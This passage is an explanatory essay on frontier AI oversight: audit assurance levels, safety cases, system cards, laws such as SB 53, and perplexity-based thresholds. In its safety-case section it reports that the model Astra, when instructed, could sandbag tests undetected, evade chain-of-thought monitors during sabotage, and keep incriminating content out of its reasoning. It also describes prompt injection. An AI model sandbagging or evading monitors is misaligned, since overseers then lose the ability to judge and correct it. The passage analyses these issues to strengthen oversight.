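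| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even if it tried to evade it | Completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography |

The levels measure confidence in the audit rather than the safety of the company, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and negligence, while those at the upper two are also meant to detect deliberate deception. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems closest to AAL-1. METR had a version without safeguards and could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, but relied on OpenAI for much of its other information.

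The proposed audits cover whole companies because an audit of a single model can mislead. A company might test the version it sells and run a more capable one internally with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an abstraction error. They want each audit to name the version and settings it covers, and to stop being valid when these change enough. Updates make an audit weaker evidence, as they do Waymo's accumulated mileage, and a finding about a language model may be out of date within days or weeks.

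Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 a million dollars or more. The upper levels could cost several million a year. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits. They acknowledge that an auditor who hopes for repeat work may hesitate to criticise a client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, and they want alternatives to payment by the audited company.

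### Safety cases without accepted evidence

An auditor still needs a claim to check, and a safety case would provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier models as just beginning, although other industries have long used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why those industries' methods don't transfer easily. A language model has no full specification, and its makers discover its abilities only after training. Often no agreed right answer exists to test against, so developers argue that a model is no worse than an earlier one or than a person. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, which can invalidate the safety case.

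On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The important change is the timing, because most of the approvals described so far apply at deployment, and models can do harm before then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

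Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that developers typically use: the model lacks a dangerous ability, controls outside the model would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Critics of frontier safety cases object that nobody has agreed on what evidence would prove any of these claims. Astra is a good test of this objection because OpenAI has published results on all three claims.

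OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks, since it found that Astra has it. For other abilities, a low test score would support that argument only if other evidence showed that Astra was trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring.

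The second argument depends partly on monitors that read the model's chain of thought and actions. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. This doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But a monitor's success at catching ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that it would catch a model trying to hide something.

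For the third argument, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the revert rate for code, the number of flags can fall because there are fewer problems or because the monitor detects fewer of them. OpenAI's other tests suggest that there were fewer problems, but fewer flags alone can't establish this when a model has become harder to monitor.

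Safety cases are still useful despite this objection. Writing out the argument for releasing Astra in this way shows that the second and third claims share a weakness, because both depend partly on what the monitors can detect. An independent reviewer could ask for evidence that doesn't come from the chain of thought, and OpenAI says developers need ways to get such evidence.

### System cards and their readers

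A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, safeguards and known problems at release. Astra's card, including its later appendices, has about 248,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, and would take nearly three hours to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day, is a much shorter version for a wider audience.

The card's seven-point opening summary includes the bad news that Astra has become harder to monitor, but gives no figure for how often the model evaded the monitors. An engineer deciding how far to trust the monitors would have to look for that figure in the body of the card. A business customer might care more about prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions meant to take over the agent reading it. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks and an earlier model resisted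 96.23 percent. If real attackers resemble the simulated ones, about 2 in 1,000 attacks would succeed against Astra, compared with 38 against the earlier model.

Other scores are easy to misread. OpenAI chose many of the test conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates are much higher than a typical user would see. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores with those in older cards, since the tests and grading change. A reader who wants to know whether models are becoming safer must therefore rely mostly on the comparisons OpenAI has selected for the current card.

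The document also changes after release. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its explanation of the alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developers intend. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had configured wrongly, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers can find these corrections in the change log, but a hospital that had copied the health scores into a purchasing report on launch day would have had the wrong figures and no reason to check the card again.

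OpenAI could count how many people open each part of the system card, as ONC might have done for clinical model cards. A better test would be whether customers who read the card configure the model more safely than those who don't. If the readers' configurations are no safer, the restrictions probably belong in the product's settings, so customers don't have to find them in a long document.

### Legal duties and shared thresholds

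Laws have begun to turn the companies' own policies into obligations. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used internally. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has written a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

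A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. An official would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise, and the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

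The scores reflect strict standards. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also led the work on which the criteria are based. The researchers assessed written commitments, so a company might do more or less than it promises. The companies may also have good reasons for flexible wording while the science is unsettled, but a regulator who has only the document can't tell whether the wording is flexible for those reasons or because the commitment is weak.

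OpenAI wants the rules to go further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes on the company's behalf that it will push for mandatory national requirements based on capability and support state laws in the meantime. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed thresholds, shared by all developers, that a developer could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which became harder with Astra.

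The company proposes perplexity, alongside other tests, as the basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive for a shared rule because developers can calculate it for any language model and it doesn't depend on a particular task.

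InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become better at planning cyberattacks without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but it calculated the values with internal code and outsiders can't verify them. To enforce such a threshold, a regulator would first need an independent auditor who could run every company's models on the same text.
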